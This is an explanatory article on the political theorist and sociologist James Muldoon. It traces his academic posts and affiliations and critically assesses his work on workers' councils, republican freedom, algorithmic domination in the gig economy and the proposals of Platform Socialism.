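# James Muldoon: career and work, from council democracy to the AI industry

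## Education, academic posts and affiliations

James Muldoon is a political theorist, now usually described as a sociologist, who writes about democracy, work and technology. He is an Assistant Professor in Business Technology and Artificial Intelligence, according to his Regent's University London staff profile. His first monograph, *Building Power to Change the World* (2020), is about the political thought of the German council movements at the end of the First World War. In *Platform Socialism* (2022), he proposed that communities should own and govern the online services they use. He wrote *Feeding the Machine* (2024), on the hidden workforce behind AI, with the internet geographer Mark Graham and the labour researcher Callum Cant. *Love Machines* (2026) is about people who form relationships with chatbots as friends, partners or therapists.

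These books cover quite different subjects. A workers' council is an assembly of delegates who are elected by workers or soldiers, answer to them, and can usually be recalled. A digital platform is an online service that connects users, workers or sellers and sets the terms on which they deal with one another. In data annotation, people label images, text or video so that developers can train AI systems on them. Muldoon took up these subjects in roughly that order, and he changed departments during that time.

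### Law, philosophy and the doctorate

Muldoon's background is in law and philosophy. In a 2023 interview with Mariam Ibrahim, which has the same title as his book *Platform Socialism*, he said he had worked as a human rights lawyer for three years before becoming an academic. He did not say where or for whom. The biographies from Regent's and from his early publisher Routledge do not mention the legal work, so the account rests on his own word, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

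In the same interview, he said his PhD was in philosophy. His thesis, *Hannah Arendt and council democracy* (2016), is about the German-American political thinker's case for government through councils. The topic would suit a politics department equally well, and he went to one next. The university that awarded the PhD is unconfirmed, because the thesis's catalogue entry doesn't name it and neither Regent's nor Essex lists his degrees on his staff page.

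Muldoon was publishing on Hannah Arendt's council system at least three years before he finished his doctorate. *The Lost Treasure of Arendt's Council System* (2013), from the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College in New York State, discussed one of his articles. The Center highlighted his reading of how the system might work in practice, with people meeting in a local council, talking, and agreeing on one member to send to the council above.

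### Exeter: lecturer and senior lecturer in political science

The earliest firm evidence that Muldoon held an academic post dates from 2018, when Routledge published *Council Democracy*, a collection he edited for the centenary of the councils, and introduced him as a lecturer in political science at the University of Exeter. He wrote the opening chapter and, with Gaard Kets, another on the workers' and soldiers' councils of Hamburg. Exeter's repository also holds his later article *After Council Communism* (2020), which traces the council idea from Dutch and German communists of the 1920s to Arendt and the mid-century French thinkers Cornelius Castoriadis and Claude Lefort.

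By 2 May 2022 he was a senior lecturer, the next grade up in most British universities. The date comes from a long video interview, the Varna Institute for Peace Research's *Platform Socialism and Coucil [sic] Democracy* (2022). He still held that post at Exeter when he spoke to Ibrahim in 2023. The evidence for his time at Exeter covers 2018 to 2023, and he may have arrived earlier.

His research changed during these years, though he stayed in the same department. A biography on platform.coop, a website for people who build platform co-operatives (digital platforms owned and run by their workers or users), describes him as a senior lecturer in political science then researching digital labour. By then he was also Head of Digital Research at Autonomy, a British think tank, and had led a publicly funded project with five food-delivery co-operatives. The biography presents this work and his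 historical research as part of the same effort to "recover forgotten ideas from the past" and use them to rethink the future.

### Essex and Regent's: the move into business schools

Muldoon next moved to Essex Business School, where his University of Essex staff page, *Dr James Muldoon*, lists him as a Reader in the Management and Marketing group. Reader is a British grade between senior lecturer and professor, and his other biographies from the period give it as Associate Professor. The staff page gives no joining date. He was still at Exeter at the time of the 2023 interview, and *Mark Graham*, an author page from Canongate, the publisher of *Feeding the Machine*, already places Muldoon at Essex, so he probably moved in 2023 or 2024. Essex lists two research council grants under 2023, one on climate and democratic reform and one on migrant workers on digital platforms, but these do not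 narrow down the date because researchers often take grants with them when they change university.

At Essex he taught a module on the social economy and another on the global ethics of AI. One of his doctoral students, Dougie Booth, received a PhD in Government on 14 November 2025 for a thesis on the energy transition in China and the United States. The two had written an article together on the revolutionary socialist Rosa Luxemburg.

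Muldoon's most recent employer on record is Regent's, a private university in London. Besides his research post, he is Course Leader for Business, Technology and Entrepreneurship, and his teaching there includes Understanding Artificial Intelligence and Exploring Artificial Intelligence. The university gives no start date, but the move seems to be recent, because SXSW London's festival biography, *James Muldoon*, calls *Love Machines* his new book and still lists him at Essex. Regent's uses nearly the same text with the affiliations changed.

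Many biographies are out of date. Essex's page still shows him as a Reader and lists his modules as current teaching. *James Muldoon*, the profile by his literary agency, Janklow & Nesbit UK, also places him at Essex and contains other errors. It calls *Platform Socialism* his first book, although the Oxford University Press monograph came out two years earlier, and in one place it lists *Feeding the Machine* as *Humans of AI*.

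### What the Oxford and Yale affiliations are

Nearly every recent biography of Muldoon mentions Oxford, where he is affiliated with the Oxford Internet Institute, a university department that studies the social effects of the internet. Readers could easily mistake this affiliation for a job. Most biographies call him a Research Associate. Regent's calls him a Research Fellow, which is a salaried position at many universities, but lists the title under "Professional Affiliations", separately from his post.

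The institute has also given the title to two academics with posts at other universities. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Professor Phoebe V. Moore* records an association that began in February 2026, while Moore was working at Essex. The institute's profile *Dr Rafael Grohmann* records one that ran from November 2024 to October 2025, while Grohmann was an assistant professor in Toronto. Both had working ties to Graham, a professor at the institute, or to Fairwork, the project he directs on working conditions in the digital economy. Muldoon works with Graham and Cant at Fairwork, so his association fits the same pattern.

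It remains unclear whether associates receive any money. The nearest written rule is from another Oxford department, Politics and International Relations, where research associations bring no employment rights, financial or administrative support, or office space (DPIR, 2022). The Internet Institute's practice may differ, but Muldoon's title probably refers to a similar unpaid affiliation.

Research associates at the Oxford Internet Institute are separate from its visiting fellows. According to the institute's *Visitor Programme*, Visiting Research Fellows stay for three to twelve months, receive no salary and normally pay the department £500 a month. Visiting Policy Fellows, who come from government, industry or civil society, stay for two years, at a fee of £12,500 to £19,000. The biographies do not describe Muldoon as either kind of fellow.

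His other current affiliation is with Yale Law School's Information Society Project, a centre for research on law and technology. Regent's lists him as an Affiliated Fellow there. The affiliation does not appear in the Essex-era biographies, which suggests that it is fairly new.

### From political theorist to sociologist

Authors usually write or approve their own biographical notes, so Muldoon's are a fair guide to how he has wanted readers to see him. The table below adds one from his time at Essex, *James Muldoon*, carried by GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston.

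| Biography | Post at the time | Account of his work |
|---|---|---|
| Routledge | Lecturer in political science, Exeter | Democratic theory, socialism, history of political thought |
| platform.coop | Senior lecturer in political science, Exeter | Digital labour and platform co-operatives; also labour history, socialism, European philosophy |
| GBH | Reader in Management, Essex | Technology and public value; freedom, power and democracy in a digital age; the hidden labour behind AI |
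| SXSW London | Associate Professor in Management, Essex | A sociologist of "the human side" of AI and other technologies |
| Regent's University London | Assistant Professor in Business Technology and AI | The same, with AI, digital labour, digital platforms and global supply chains as research interests |

Muldoon's short biographies gradually drop the vocabulary of political theory. Socialism disappears after Exeter, while freedom, power and democracy remain into the Essex years before they too disappear. The biographies now begin with the word "sociologist". He was already in a business school when he began to use that label, and none of his known posts has been in sociology. The label fits a change of method better than a change of department, since his recent books draw on interviews and fieldwork, which are routine in sociology but rare in political theory.

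"Sociologist" is a reasonable name for what Muldoon mostly does now, but he has not broken with his earlier work in political theory. Essex records twenty journal articles by him since 2020, and he is the sole author of only two. Both are political theory, one on a socialist republican idea of freedom and the other on whether citizens should own their data individually or control it in common. He did most of his research on workers and AI companies with co-authors, including Graham, Cant, Boxi Wu and Paul Apostolidis. He continued to publish theory after the fieldwork began. The article on Luxemburg came out in 2024, and in 2025 he contributed to two group discussions in *Contemporary Political Theory*, one on climate politics and one on democracy in a digital age.

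In the interview with Ibrahim, Muldoon said he came to technology as an outsider and wanted to write about platforms as someone who "started from the political questions rather than the technical ones". By 2023, he said, interest had moved from platforms to AI, and questions about who owns platforms and data had become "less trendy". His own research also moved to AI, though he kept asking about ownership.

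### Public teaching and journalism

Muldoon has also taught philosophy outside universities. A biography from his Exeter years, Everand's *James Muldoon*, calls him a "YouTube philosopher" on the channel Political Philosophy and adds that he works directly with digital businesses that want to adopt fairer working practices. His 2022 interview with the Varna Institute for Peace Research runs for well over an hour and covers topics including Machiavelli, the Paris Commune, guild socialism, the film *The Social Dilemma* and Foucault's debt to Hegel. The first topic on its timeline is the Melbourne School of Continental Philosophy, which offers courses to the general public, but the timeline does not explain his connection with it.

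According to Janklow & Nesbit UK, his journalism has appeared in the *Guardian*, *Time*, the *Sydney Morning Herald* and the *Huffington Post*, and in four smaller outlets, mostly on the left: *Jacobin*, *openDemocracy*, *Tribune* and the Australian magazine *Overland*. A biography from the bookseller Porchlight Books, *James Muldoon*, adds the *Los Angeles Times* and the BBC. It also credits him with five books, though the total depends on how one counts the collections he edited.

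### Other people called James Muldoon

At least two other authors share Muldoon's name, a historian of the Middle Ages and a medical researcher, and automated databases mix the three together. The Rankless profile *James Muldoon*, which draws on the open database OpenAlex, credits one person with 78 papers and 639 citations. Thirteen of the papers are in surgery, and eight deal with diverticular disease, a bowel condition, which is as many as the profile counts on the digital economy. The supposed co-authors include Boxi Wu, who did write with the political theorist, and James Brundage, a historian of medieval church law, who belongs on the medieval historian's list. The totals therefore don't measure how often other scholars cite the political theorist.

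Book sites also confuse Muldoon with the historian of the same name. British Authors' *James Muldoon Books In Order* prints the Essex academic's biography beneath both his own *The German Revolution and Political Theory* and the historian's *John Adams and the Constitutional History of the Medieval British Empire*.

The university lists are safer, but neither is complete. Essex's list includes only two of his books, omitting *Platform Socialism* and the 2020 monograph. The dates can also differ. Regent's dates the article on data ownership to 2022 and Essex dates it to 2025, probably because journals often publish a paper online long before they assign it to an issue.

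## Historical and theoretical work on workers' councils and freedom

From 2011 to 2020 Muldoon wrote chiefly about council democracy, a system of government through linked councils with wide participation that either replaces a parliament or works alongside one. He asked what the councils of 1918 had been trying to do and whether people in parliamentary democracies can learn from them. From this work he developed a theory of freedom that covers the workplace as well as the state.

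### How a council system works

A council system starts in a single place, usually a workplace or a barracks. The people there meet, debate what to do and elect delegates, who take the meeting's instructions to a council for the whole city or industry. That council may send delegates to a regional or national one. *Workers' Councils and Radical Democracy* (Popp-Madsen and Kets, 2021) describes the version that council communists worked out between the wars. Delegates have a binding mandate, which means they must follow the meeting's decisions rather than their own judgement, and they can be recalled immediately. Higher councils coordinate, but ultimate power stays with the local ones.

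Much of this design goes back to Karl Marx's account of the Paris Commune, the radical government that ran the city in the spring of 1871. Its delegates made the laws, carried them out and earned a workman's wage. The Commune was organised by city district, but the council communists based their councils in workplaces, which left it unclear whether people who could not work would have any say.

After sailors mutinied at Kiel in early November 1918, workers and soldiers formed councils across Germany and the Kaiser abdicated, as Muldoon recounts in *Reclaiming the Best of Karl Kautsky* (Jacobin, 2019). In many cities the councils were briefly the highest authority. The Social Democratic Party (SPD), which dominated the new government, wanted an elected parliament and little change to the economy. Rosa Luxemburg's Spartacus group and the Revolutionary Shop Stewards, a network of factory organisers,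 wanted the councils to become the country's central institutions. That December, most delegates at a national congress of councils in Berlin voted for elections to a national assembly.

After an uprising in Berlin in January 1919, the government used force. It relied on the Freikorps, bands of right-wing ex-soldiers who murdered Luxemburg and shot hundreds of workers, according to *The "Best" of Karl Kautsky Isn't Good Enough* (Post, 2019). Some factory councils survived, but the unions had absorbed them by 1924. Their successors are bodies in which workers cooperate with management.

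### Arendt's councils and the historical ones

Muldoon became interested in workers' councils through Hannah Arendt, who praised them in *On Revolution* (1963) as the lost treasure of the revolutionary tradition. *The Lost Treasure of Arendt's Council System* (2011) defends her support for councils as an answer to a real problem about constitutions, though most of her interpreters had treated it as an aberration.

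Constituent power is the power of a people to give themselves a constitution. In the usual account, which began with the French revolutionary Emmanuel Sieyès, this is the highest power in a state, but it lapses once the constitution is in place, and citizens withdraw from politics. Muldoon argued that Arendt's councils would let citizens keep some of that power. The councils would be lasting institutions, with civil and political rights secured, but any willing citizen could take part in them and continue to reshape the political order. He called this a "blending together of constituent power and constitutional form".

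An obvious objection to councils is that the keenest citizens would rule everyone else. Muldoon accepted that participants would have more power than people who stayed away. According to Jeffrey Champlin, who reviewed the article for the Hannah Arendt Center, Muldoon didn't think this a major drawback, since most Americans do not vote anyway. That is a weak reply, because it shows only that councils might be no worse than the system he was criticising. Champlin objected instead that Muldoon had claimed Alain Badiou, Jacques Rancière and Antonio Negri, all critics of liberal democracy, owed Arendt an unacknowledged debt, but had developed the case only for Negri.

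The central argument has lasted better. Popp-Madsen's *Visions of Council Democracy* (2021) also presents councils as a way to make constituent power permanent without exhausting it. This support is not quite independent, because Popp-Madsen had contributed a chapter to Muldoon's 2018 collection, and he and Gaard Kets thank Muldoon for comments on their joint article.

By 2016 Muldoon was more critical of Arendt. *The Origins of Hannah Arendt's Council System* (2016) traced her interest in councils to her own Jewish writings of the 1930s and 1940s and to the council communist tradition of Luxemburg and of Arendt's husband, Heinrich Blücher. These sources placed her closer to the socialist left than her readers had supposed, which made it stranger that she had left out so much of that tradition's socialism. Arendt's councils were neighbourhood bodies, whose predecessors were the popular societies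 of revolutionary Paris and the townships of colonial America. She thought many councils had failed because they tried to run the economy, and she denied that they had wanted a classless society.

Muldoon argued in his thesis that this was historically wrong. He kept Arendt's view that councils embody political freedom, but examined what the German and Russian councils had done after the First World War. He found that they dealt with political and economic affairs together and tried to bring democracy into every part of social life. He concluded that Arendt had fitted them into her own categories and disregarded their delegates' socialism. The German record supports him. Workers formed many of the councils in factories, and one of the main disputes of the revolution was over "socialisation", or how to put industry under democratic control. But others had already made similar complaints about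 Arendt, and Popp-Madsen and Kets cite Mike McConkey (1991) and John Medearis (2004).

### The edited volumes and the later history of the idea

Muldoon's two collections drew on a wider range of historical evidence. In *Council Democracy* (2018), he defined council democracy as an attempt to reconcile "workers' control over production, and a universal conception of democracy". These aims can conflict because workers are only part of the public. His chapter with Kets on Hamburg is relevant to this conflict. Reviewing the book for the LSE Review of Books, Babak Amini noted that the Hamburg evidence undercuts another contributor's sharp opposition between councils and parliament.

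Kets and Muldoon edited the next collection, *The German Revolution and Political Theory* (2019). In his own chapter, Muldoon distinguished the revolution's participants from later theorists. The Revolutionary Shop Stewards tended to see the councils as the first structures of a post-capitalist society. Council communism as a doctrine took shape gradually, through arguments inside the Communist International, the Moscow-led alliance of communist parties. Its adherents came to care less about the council as an institution than about the principle that workers must free themselves. The left still argues about whether these thinkers made the council an end in itself. A contributor to The Brooklyn Rail's *Thinking About Communism* (2025) rejects that charge and points out that by 1920 they were already criticising the tame councils of the new German republic.

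In "After Council Communism" (2020), Muldoon traced the idea of the councils after the Second World War. Small revolutionary groups had preserved it, but he concluded that the councils had become a "utopian placeholder" for the post-war theorists who adopted it. Castoriadis used them to think about human creativity, Lefort about power that limits itself, and Arendt about political freedom. This explains Arendt's mistake better than carelessness would, since she was writing for a Cold War audience about a movement that had ended decades earlier. It also raises an awkward question about Muldoon's own work, because he too was using the councils to think about something else.

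### *Building Power to Change the World*

Muldoon (2020) brought this research together in *Building Power to Change the World*, his first monograph on the councils. He had published a monograph on Hegel in 2014. The core of the 2020 book reconstructs the views of three socialists who disagreed about what the councils were for.

Muldoon takes from Anton Pannekoek, a Dutch astronomer and council communist, the idea that freedom is something people do together. On this view, people are free when they can jointly remove the obstacles in their way and control the institutions they share. Pannekoek wanted workers' councils to replace parliament and was prepared to exclude other classes from power.

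Luxemburg also saw the councils as pillars of a new order, but Muldoon is most interested in what she thought self-government would demand of people. Lenin had praised factory discipline, but Luxemburg thought workers had learned obedience in the factory and would have to unlearn it by taking part in politics and making mistakes. She called habits such as solidarity, public spirit and self-discipline "socialist civic virtues".

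The book's most surprising figure is Karl Kautsky, the most authoritative Marxist in Europe before 1914. Lenin denounced him as a renegade, and later readers have mostly remembered him as a mechanical determinist. Muldoon finds a more interesting thinker in the writings of 1918–19, when Kautsky wanted a parliament elected by universal suffrage, wide powers for local government, and permanent workers' councils to keep pressure on parliament from outside. He objected to a state based on councils alone because it would shut out people without factory jobs, including many women, peasants and the unemployed.

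This reflects a deeper disagreement about whether workers have a single interest. If they do, it matters less that some are missing from the council, because those present will want the same things. Kautsky doubted that they do. He expected workers in a strong position to use their councils for their own advantage, just as other groups would, and he wanted a parliament in which the rest of the public could check them.

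Muldoon doesn't settle in the book whether councils should replace parliament or supplement it, which is a serious omission in a work meant to be relevant today. He also gives little detail on how councils ran from day to day. He is clearer in *A Socialist Republican Theory of Freedom and Government* (2018), where he sides with Kautsky on the main constitutional question. He rejects class rule even as a temporary measure and says Kautsky "convincingly argued" for equal democratic rights for all citizens.

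### Domination at work

That article contains Muldoon's most developed argument about freedom. The argument belongs to republicanism in the old sense, which a post on the Oxford politics blog OxPol describes as centred on "self-governing citizens". The best-known modern republican, the philosopher Philip Pettit, defines freedom as the absence of domination. People are dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is not used. Radical republicans apply this test to workplaces and the economy as well as the state.

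If a manager can change a warehouse packer's shifts or dismiss her without giving a reason she could challenge, he can still dominate her by Pettit's definition, even if he is a decent man who has never done either. Her week depends on his goodwill, and she has to keep it.

A common republican remedy for a manager's power over a warehouse packer is to make it easier for her to leave. Muldoon follows Keith Breen, a critic of Pettit, in thinking this inadequate, because the manager keeps that power over everyone who stays. He also draws on Marx, who observed that a worker can leave one employer but "cannot leave the whole class of buyers". The packer must work for someone who owns a warehouse because she doesn't own one herself.

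Pettit holds that a market can narrow people's choices without dominating them, provided the result is the unintended effect of many separate decisions. Muldoon disagrees and sides with Alex Gourevitch, who replies that people made the rules of property and employment and that the wealthy work to keep those rules in their favour. This reply shows that the packer's position results from rules that people made and a legislature could change. It is less clear that the reply shows domination, because Pettit could agree that the rules are unjust and still say that no one in particular holds arbitrary power over her until she signs a contract.

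Kandiyali (2022), in *Should Socialists be Republicans?*, raises a related objection to left republicans in general, arguing that other ideas of freedom can also explain why workers are unfree when they lack access to the means of production or depend on the market, and that there are good reasons to prefer those ideas. This objection applies less to Muldoon than to some, because he doesn't rely on non-domination alone. If a new law stopped the manager from changing shifts without cause, the packer would be safer, but she would still have no say in how the warehouse runs. For Muldoon, taking part in such decisions is itself a component of freedom, which he calls "collective autonomy". Isaiah Berlin and Pettit both feared that ideas of this kind let a supposedly rational group rule everyone else. Muldoon answers that citizens need only see one another as free and equal, without having to agree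 on how to live.

Muldoon adds a further kind of domination, in which people accept an unequal arrangement as natural because those who benefit from it control the media, schools and other institutions that shape what people believe. This is the least secure part of the theory, because claiming that a worker has been misled about her interests requires knowing what her real interests are, and Muldoon admits that theorists have not found a satisfactory way to decide this.

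The institutions Muldoon proposes come largely from Kautsky. In a warehouse, for example, a workers' committee would manage working conditions. It would not own the business outright, because workers in rich industries could then profit at the public's expense. Other bodies would coordinate between workplaces, and a national body would direct investment. Workers, organised consumers and state officials would each hold a third of the national body's seats, so workers could not carry a vote alone. Municipalities would own and run local services. Parliament, the courts and the rule of law would remain, unlike in the communist hope that the state will wither away.

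The economics are underdeveloped. Muldoon says that Kautsky did not envisage using prices to allocate goods, but also that enterprises would reinvest their profits. He doesn't explain how they would calculate profits without prices.

### The argument over Kautsky

Muldoon published a shorter version of the argument for American socialists in *Jacobin* in January 2019, and it drew several replies. Charlie Post objected first to the history. He wrote that the councils had organised unemployed, clerical and retail workers, so Kautsky's complaint about exclusion was "demagogic and wrong". Post may be right about many of the councils, but the complaint has more force against council theory, since Pannekoek and his allies reserved the councils for people who took part in production.

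Post's larger objection was to the strategy. Kautsky chaired the new government's Socialisation Commission, but the SPD ignored his plans. Post argued that this was no accident, because an elected socialist government faces owners who can withhold investment, officials who can obstruct it and an army that can remove it, as happened in Chile in 1973. To survive, it would need workers' councils strong enough to take over the state, which Kautsky had hoped to avoid. Muldoon had already conceded that Kautsky was too cautious and "too naive" about the SPD. His academic article does not answer Post because, as he says at the end, it offers no strategy.

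Other critics questioned his use of the texts. Eric Blanc, in Jacobin's *Why Kautsky Was Right (and Why You Should Care)* (2019), complained that both Muldoon and Post concentrated on the German Revolution and blurred the difference between the radical Kautsky of earlier decades and the more moderate Kautsky of later years. Macnair (2019), in *Fabian or anarchist?*, called Muldoon's reading of Kautsky's 1919 programme somewhat "innocent". In that programme, Kautsky wanted to replace strikes with less destructive methods once workers held political power, and to have an official manage each nationalised company, with bonuses to keep the staff diligent.

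This is the most damaging criticism, because it concerns what Muldoon values in Kautsky. If an industrial council appoints the warehouse manager and discourages the packers from striking, the packers may have exchanged one boss for another. Muldoon can reply, as he does in the academic article, that he never meant to follow any single thinker faithfully and was free to leave those passages out. But then Kautsky's name lends the proposal little support, and it has to be defended on its own merits.

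Macnair also faulted Kautsky for ignoring the police and judges as political forces in their own right. The criticism about the police is a little unfair, since Muldoon quotes a passage from the same programme that hands policing to local authorities. Macnair makes a stronger point about judges, noting that German courts in the 1920s worked against social democratic governments and were lenient towards far-right violence.

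### What short-lived councils can show

The simplest objection to all this work is that the councils did not last. How much that matters depends on why they failed. Popp-Madsen and Kets attribute their failure mainly to violent resistance by the authorities, and an institution that soldiers have crushed has not been fairly tested. They also find faults in the councils' design. If miners give their delegates a binding mandate to keep coal for the local town, and power workers elsewhere bind theirs to demand it, neither side can compromise without going back to its members. Councils were often slow and hesitant for this sort of reason.

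In *The Problem with the German...*, a contributor to the American socialist journal New Politics is harsher about the Berlin movement, and argues that its leaders could not see beyond their city or their factories and had no strategy for challenging the unions or the SPD. If so, they had lost much of their chance of success before the Freikorps arrived.

Muldoon conceded in his thesis that the councils "do not present a model that could be replicated today". But he argued that they still show that elections alone do not allow widespread participation or keep elites accountable. He also valued them as an example of working people building organisations strong enough to restrain the powerful and make citizens more equal.

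The example of the councils proves less than Muldoon needs. Large numbers of people did govern themselves through councils for a time, so ordinary workers are capable of more than voting every few years. But a few months of revolution cannot show that they would keep turning up to meetings for twenty years. And when the councils' delegates met in December 1918, most of them chose a parliament. Luxemburg blamed the hold of bourgeois ideas over the workers, which Muldoon, citing her, treats as an example of ideological domination. But the delegates may have thought, as Kautsky did, that everyone should have a vote.

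Amini raised a different difficulty, that the introduction to *Council Democracy* does not explain how the concepts should change as capitalism changes. In a chapter of the same book, Donny Gluckstein examines why councils arose in cities with large metalworking industries, such as Berlin, Petrograd and Turin. Workers in a big plant could meet at the gate and elect someone they knew. Many workers now have no such place to meet, including the gig workers to whom Muldoon later applied the idea of domination.

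Historical research was the right way to correct Arendt about what the delegates of 1918 wanted. Reading Kautsky and Luxemburg closely can also recover options that later democrats forgot, and Muldoon's argument about the warehouse can be sound even if no council ever succeeded. But texts from 1919 cannot establish whether a board of workers, consumers and officials would run an industry well today, or how many people would want to sit on one. Answering those questions would require evidence from organisations that exist now.

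## Proposals for democratic ownership of digital platforms

### The turn to platforms

Muldoon was writing about digital platforms by April 2020, when openDemocracy published his article on Covid's effect on Airbnb. He reused it in *Platform Socialism*, along with two *Jacobin* articles from the same year, one in favour of digital co-operatives and one proposing to make Facebook a public utility. He told Ibrahim that he wrote the book as a kind of successor to *Platform Capitalism* by Nick Srnicek, a lecturer in the digital economy. Srnicek had analysed how platforms make money, and Muldoon wanted to describe what could replace them.

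He did the more practical part of this work through Autonomy, a think tank that studies how work is changing and proposes policies in response. As its Head of Digital Research, he led the food-delivery project and brought together academics and policy writers. Autonomy's *Platforming Equality* (2020), which he edited with its director of research, Will Stronge, collects short papers by Srnicek, McKenzie Wark, Dalia Gebrial and others. Each contributor examined a neglected problem in the digital economy and recommended a response for activists, city authorities or governments. Niels van Doorn, for example, wrote about apps that keep changing what they pay for each job, a practice that became important in Muldoon's next article on domination.

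### How an app can dominate a rider

In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (2022), Muldoon and Paul Raekstad, a political theorist at the University of Amsterdam, applied the republican idea of domination to people who deliver food or drive passengers for apps. On their account, people are dominated when they cannot control the power that others have to interfere with their choices. The domination is algorithmic when software directly determines some or all of how that power operates, without a human having to interpret its instructions.

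Interference includes penalizing an option as well as removing it. Suppose a delivery rider can accept a job, wait for a better one or log off. If the company marks her down for waiting, she still has three options, but one is now worse, and she had no say in the change.

One evening, the app might offer her a job, and she would have to decide quickly with only the information the company chooses to show. The company would record every part of her work, while she and other riders swapped guesses on WhatsApp about how the system works. Muldoon and Raekstad cite one study in which Uber drivers had to accept trips without knowing the destination.

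The company can also change the fee from one minute to the next. It can raise pay to bring riders out at busy times and tailor offers to a particular rider's past behaviour. The rider must decide whether to accept a low fee or wait for a better one, without knowing whether refusing will affect her later offers.

Then the customer rates her. If her ratings are low or she refuses too many jobs, the company can review her account or close it, which the industry calls "deactivation". Some workers have lost their accounts to an automated decision, without warning or any right to contest it. As a contractor, the rider also lacks an employee's protection against unfair dismissal.

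Muldoon and Raekstad hold the owners and managers responsible, because they chose the system and keep it running. The software extends the power that bosses already had. It can adjust the pay of a thousand riders every few minutes, which no human supervisor could do, though a supervisor might listen to a rider's excuse. A company that paid better would still hold the same power, so Muldoon and Raekstad put little faith in voluntary promises to improve.

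Their account of information is the weakest part of the argument. Hiding an address makes it harder for a rider to choose well, but it does not remove or penalise an option, so it fits their definition only by supporting the other powers. Pay and deactivation fit much better. Their argument also relies on other researchers' studies, and companies can change their apps, so each case needs fresh evidence.

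The companies reply that riders are unusually free because they decide when to work. Muldoon and Raekstad accept that workers value this, but point out that companies change pay to influence those decisions. Philip Pettit and Robert Taylor offer a more serious objection, that workers might have enough control if a competitive market or a basic income made it easy to leave. Muldoon and Raekstad mention this only in a note. A rider with three delivery apps on her phone is less dependent on any one of them. Muldoon's earlier answer, taken from Marx, would be that she still has to work for somebody, but that is a complaint about the whole economy, and management by algorithm adds little to it.

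Muldoon and Raekstad argue that the same software need not be a means of domination if the riders control it. Their example is CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle delivery co-operatives whose dispatch system matches couriers with orders and calculates their routes. Members can decide together how long a delivery should take and set up a proper appeal for anyone facing discipline. They also quote Rosa Luxemburg's warning that co-operatives in a competitive market must either exploit themselves or dissolve. They reply that some large co-operatives have survived, but they advise caution.

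### The argument of *Platform Socialism*

In the book, Muldoon extends this concern from workers to everyone who uses a platform. He told Brittain in *Democratise Big Tech* (2022) that many platforms are "value capture devices". Their owners found it more profitable to build the place where other people work, trade and talk than to do those things themselves. Facebook's users write the posts that keep other users there, and the company sells advertising around those posts.

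Muldoon uses the term "community-washing" for the way companies describe this business as a service to communities. He told Ibrahim that many of them began using such language only around 2015 or 2016, when they were already large and under criticism. The timing supports his suspicion that the language was public relations. His own argument still requires the communities to be real, since he thinks they produce the value, and the timing doesn't show otherwise. His stronger example is Airbnb, which presents itself as a friend of neighbourhoods while short-term lets push up housing costs and drive residents out.

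Big Tech already had plenty of critics when Muldoon wrote. Harloe (2022), in *What alternative idea is big enough to take on Big Tech*, noted that Muldoon works through their main complaints about privacy, monopoly and surveillance. The best known of these critics was Shoshana Zuboff, whose *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* describes how companies collect data on people's behaviour to predict and influence it. Muldoon thinks she explains the advertising business well but mistakes it for a rogue form of capitalism. He sees it as ordinary capitalism "with digital toys", and thinks companies would still pursue profit if the surveillance stopped. He also objects to her focus on individual autonomy, because neither a well-meaning chief executive nor an unhappy user can do much to change how the market works.

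This disagreement affects what reformers should do. A ban on tracking would hurt Google and Facebook, but a delivery company that earns its money from commissions could continue much as before. Muldoon is right that surveillance cannot be the whole problem. He suggests that this makes privacy a secondary matter, but it does not, because a publicly owned platform could spy on people too.

Muldoon is closer to the antitrust reformers, who want to break up the largest companies and restore competition. He agrees that the companies are too big and need tighter regulation, but he objects to the remedy because several smaller companies would still answer to their shareholders, and more competition would extend the market further into online life. Antitrust reformers could reply that users who can switch to another platform already have some power, and may prefer that to a vote.

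Muldoon's alternative is social ownership of digital assets, with democratic control by the people they affect. He distinguishes this from nationalisation, which in the twentieth century often left workers and users with little say. He also rejects handing each platform to its workers, because a few thousand engineers, mostly in the United States, would control services on which billions of people depend. His argument resembles Kautsky's objection to government by workers' councils alone, and Muldoon again notes that many people have no full-time paid job.

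Ownership and governance can also be separate. A city or a public fund could pay for expensive data centres while a smaller community decides how to run the service that uses them. Muldoon would put the profits that now go to shareholders into public wealth funds, and treat data as a common resource for solving shared problems. His favourite example is the DECODE project, in which residents of Barcelona and Amsterdam placed sensors in their neighbourhoods to measure noise and air quality, and shared the results while keeping their personal information private.

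He presents all this as a goal to work towards and invites others to amend it. Marx and Engels refused to write recipes for a future society, but Muldoon thinks socialists have suffered from having so little to propose.

### Guild socialism and a public search engine

Muldoon went back to two socialists of the council era for principles to decide who should own what. G. D. H. Cole was a leading thinker of guild socialism, a British movement that wanted self-governing associations of workers to run industry in cooperation with consumers and the wider public. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, worked on plans to socialise the economy of Bavaria during the revolution of 1919. Mahnič, who reviewed the book for the LSE Review of Books, explains that Muldoon took from them a pluralist form of socialism and a wariness of a large central state.

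Cole thought people need different kinds of representation for different parts of their lives. A courier is also a customer and a resident, and no single body can represent her in all three roles. Muldoon applies this to platforms by asking what a service does and who depends on it. He adds the principle of subsidiarity, which means running each service at the most local level that still works. Couriers could have a worker co-operative. Ride-hailing and short-term lets need more capital and affect transport and housing, so he would give them to cities.

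At the other end of the scale, Muldoon proposes a single public search engine run by a not-for-profit foundation, because twenty separate indexes of the web would waste effort when one can serve everyone. It would be free to use, with no advertising or tracking. Users from any country could become members and help decide how it develops. Staff would have special rights over their own working conditions but could not decide alone how the service runs.

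The most obvious difficulty is money. Muldoon compares the service to Wikipedia but concedes that it would need far more investment to index the web and run data centres. He has also proposed a Global Digital Services Organisation, a United Nations agency modelled on the International Labour Organization, to widen internet access and pay for public technology, particularly in poorer countries. A levy on the big technology companies would fund the agency at first, and member states would fund it later. It would therefore depend on governments, including those that profit most from the present arrangement. He calls the agency "just one possibility" and admits that democracy works imperfectly in existing international bodies.

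A new search engine would also face network effects, the advantage a platform gains as more people use it. Google uses years of data from its users' searches to improve its results, and few people would switch to a worse service just because it was democratic. Muldoon's other suggestion, turning Google into a foundation, avoids this problem. But it requires a government able to take over one of the world's richest companies, and he does not explain how that would happen.

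Muldoon has a better answer to network effects for social media. He wants many self-governing communities that use shared technical standards, so that people on different services can still talk to one another, as they can with email. A small network would then be useful from its first day. But regulators could impose the same standards on private companies, so this solution doesn't by itself require social ownership.

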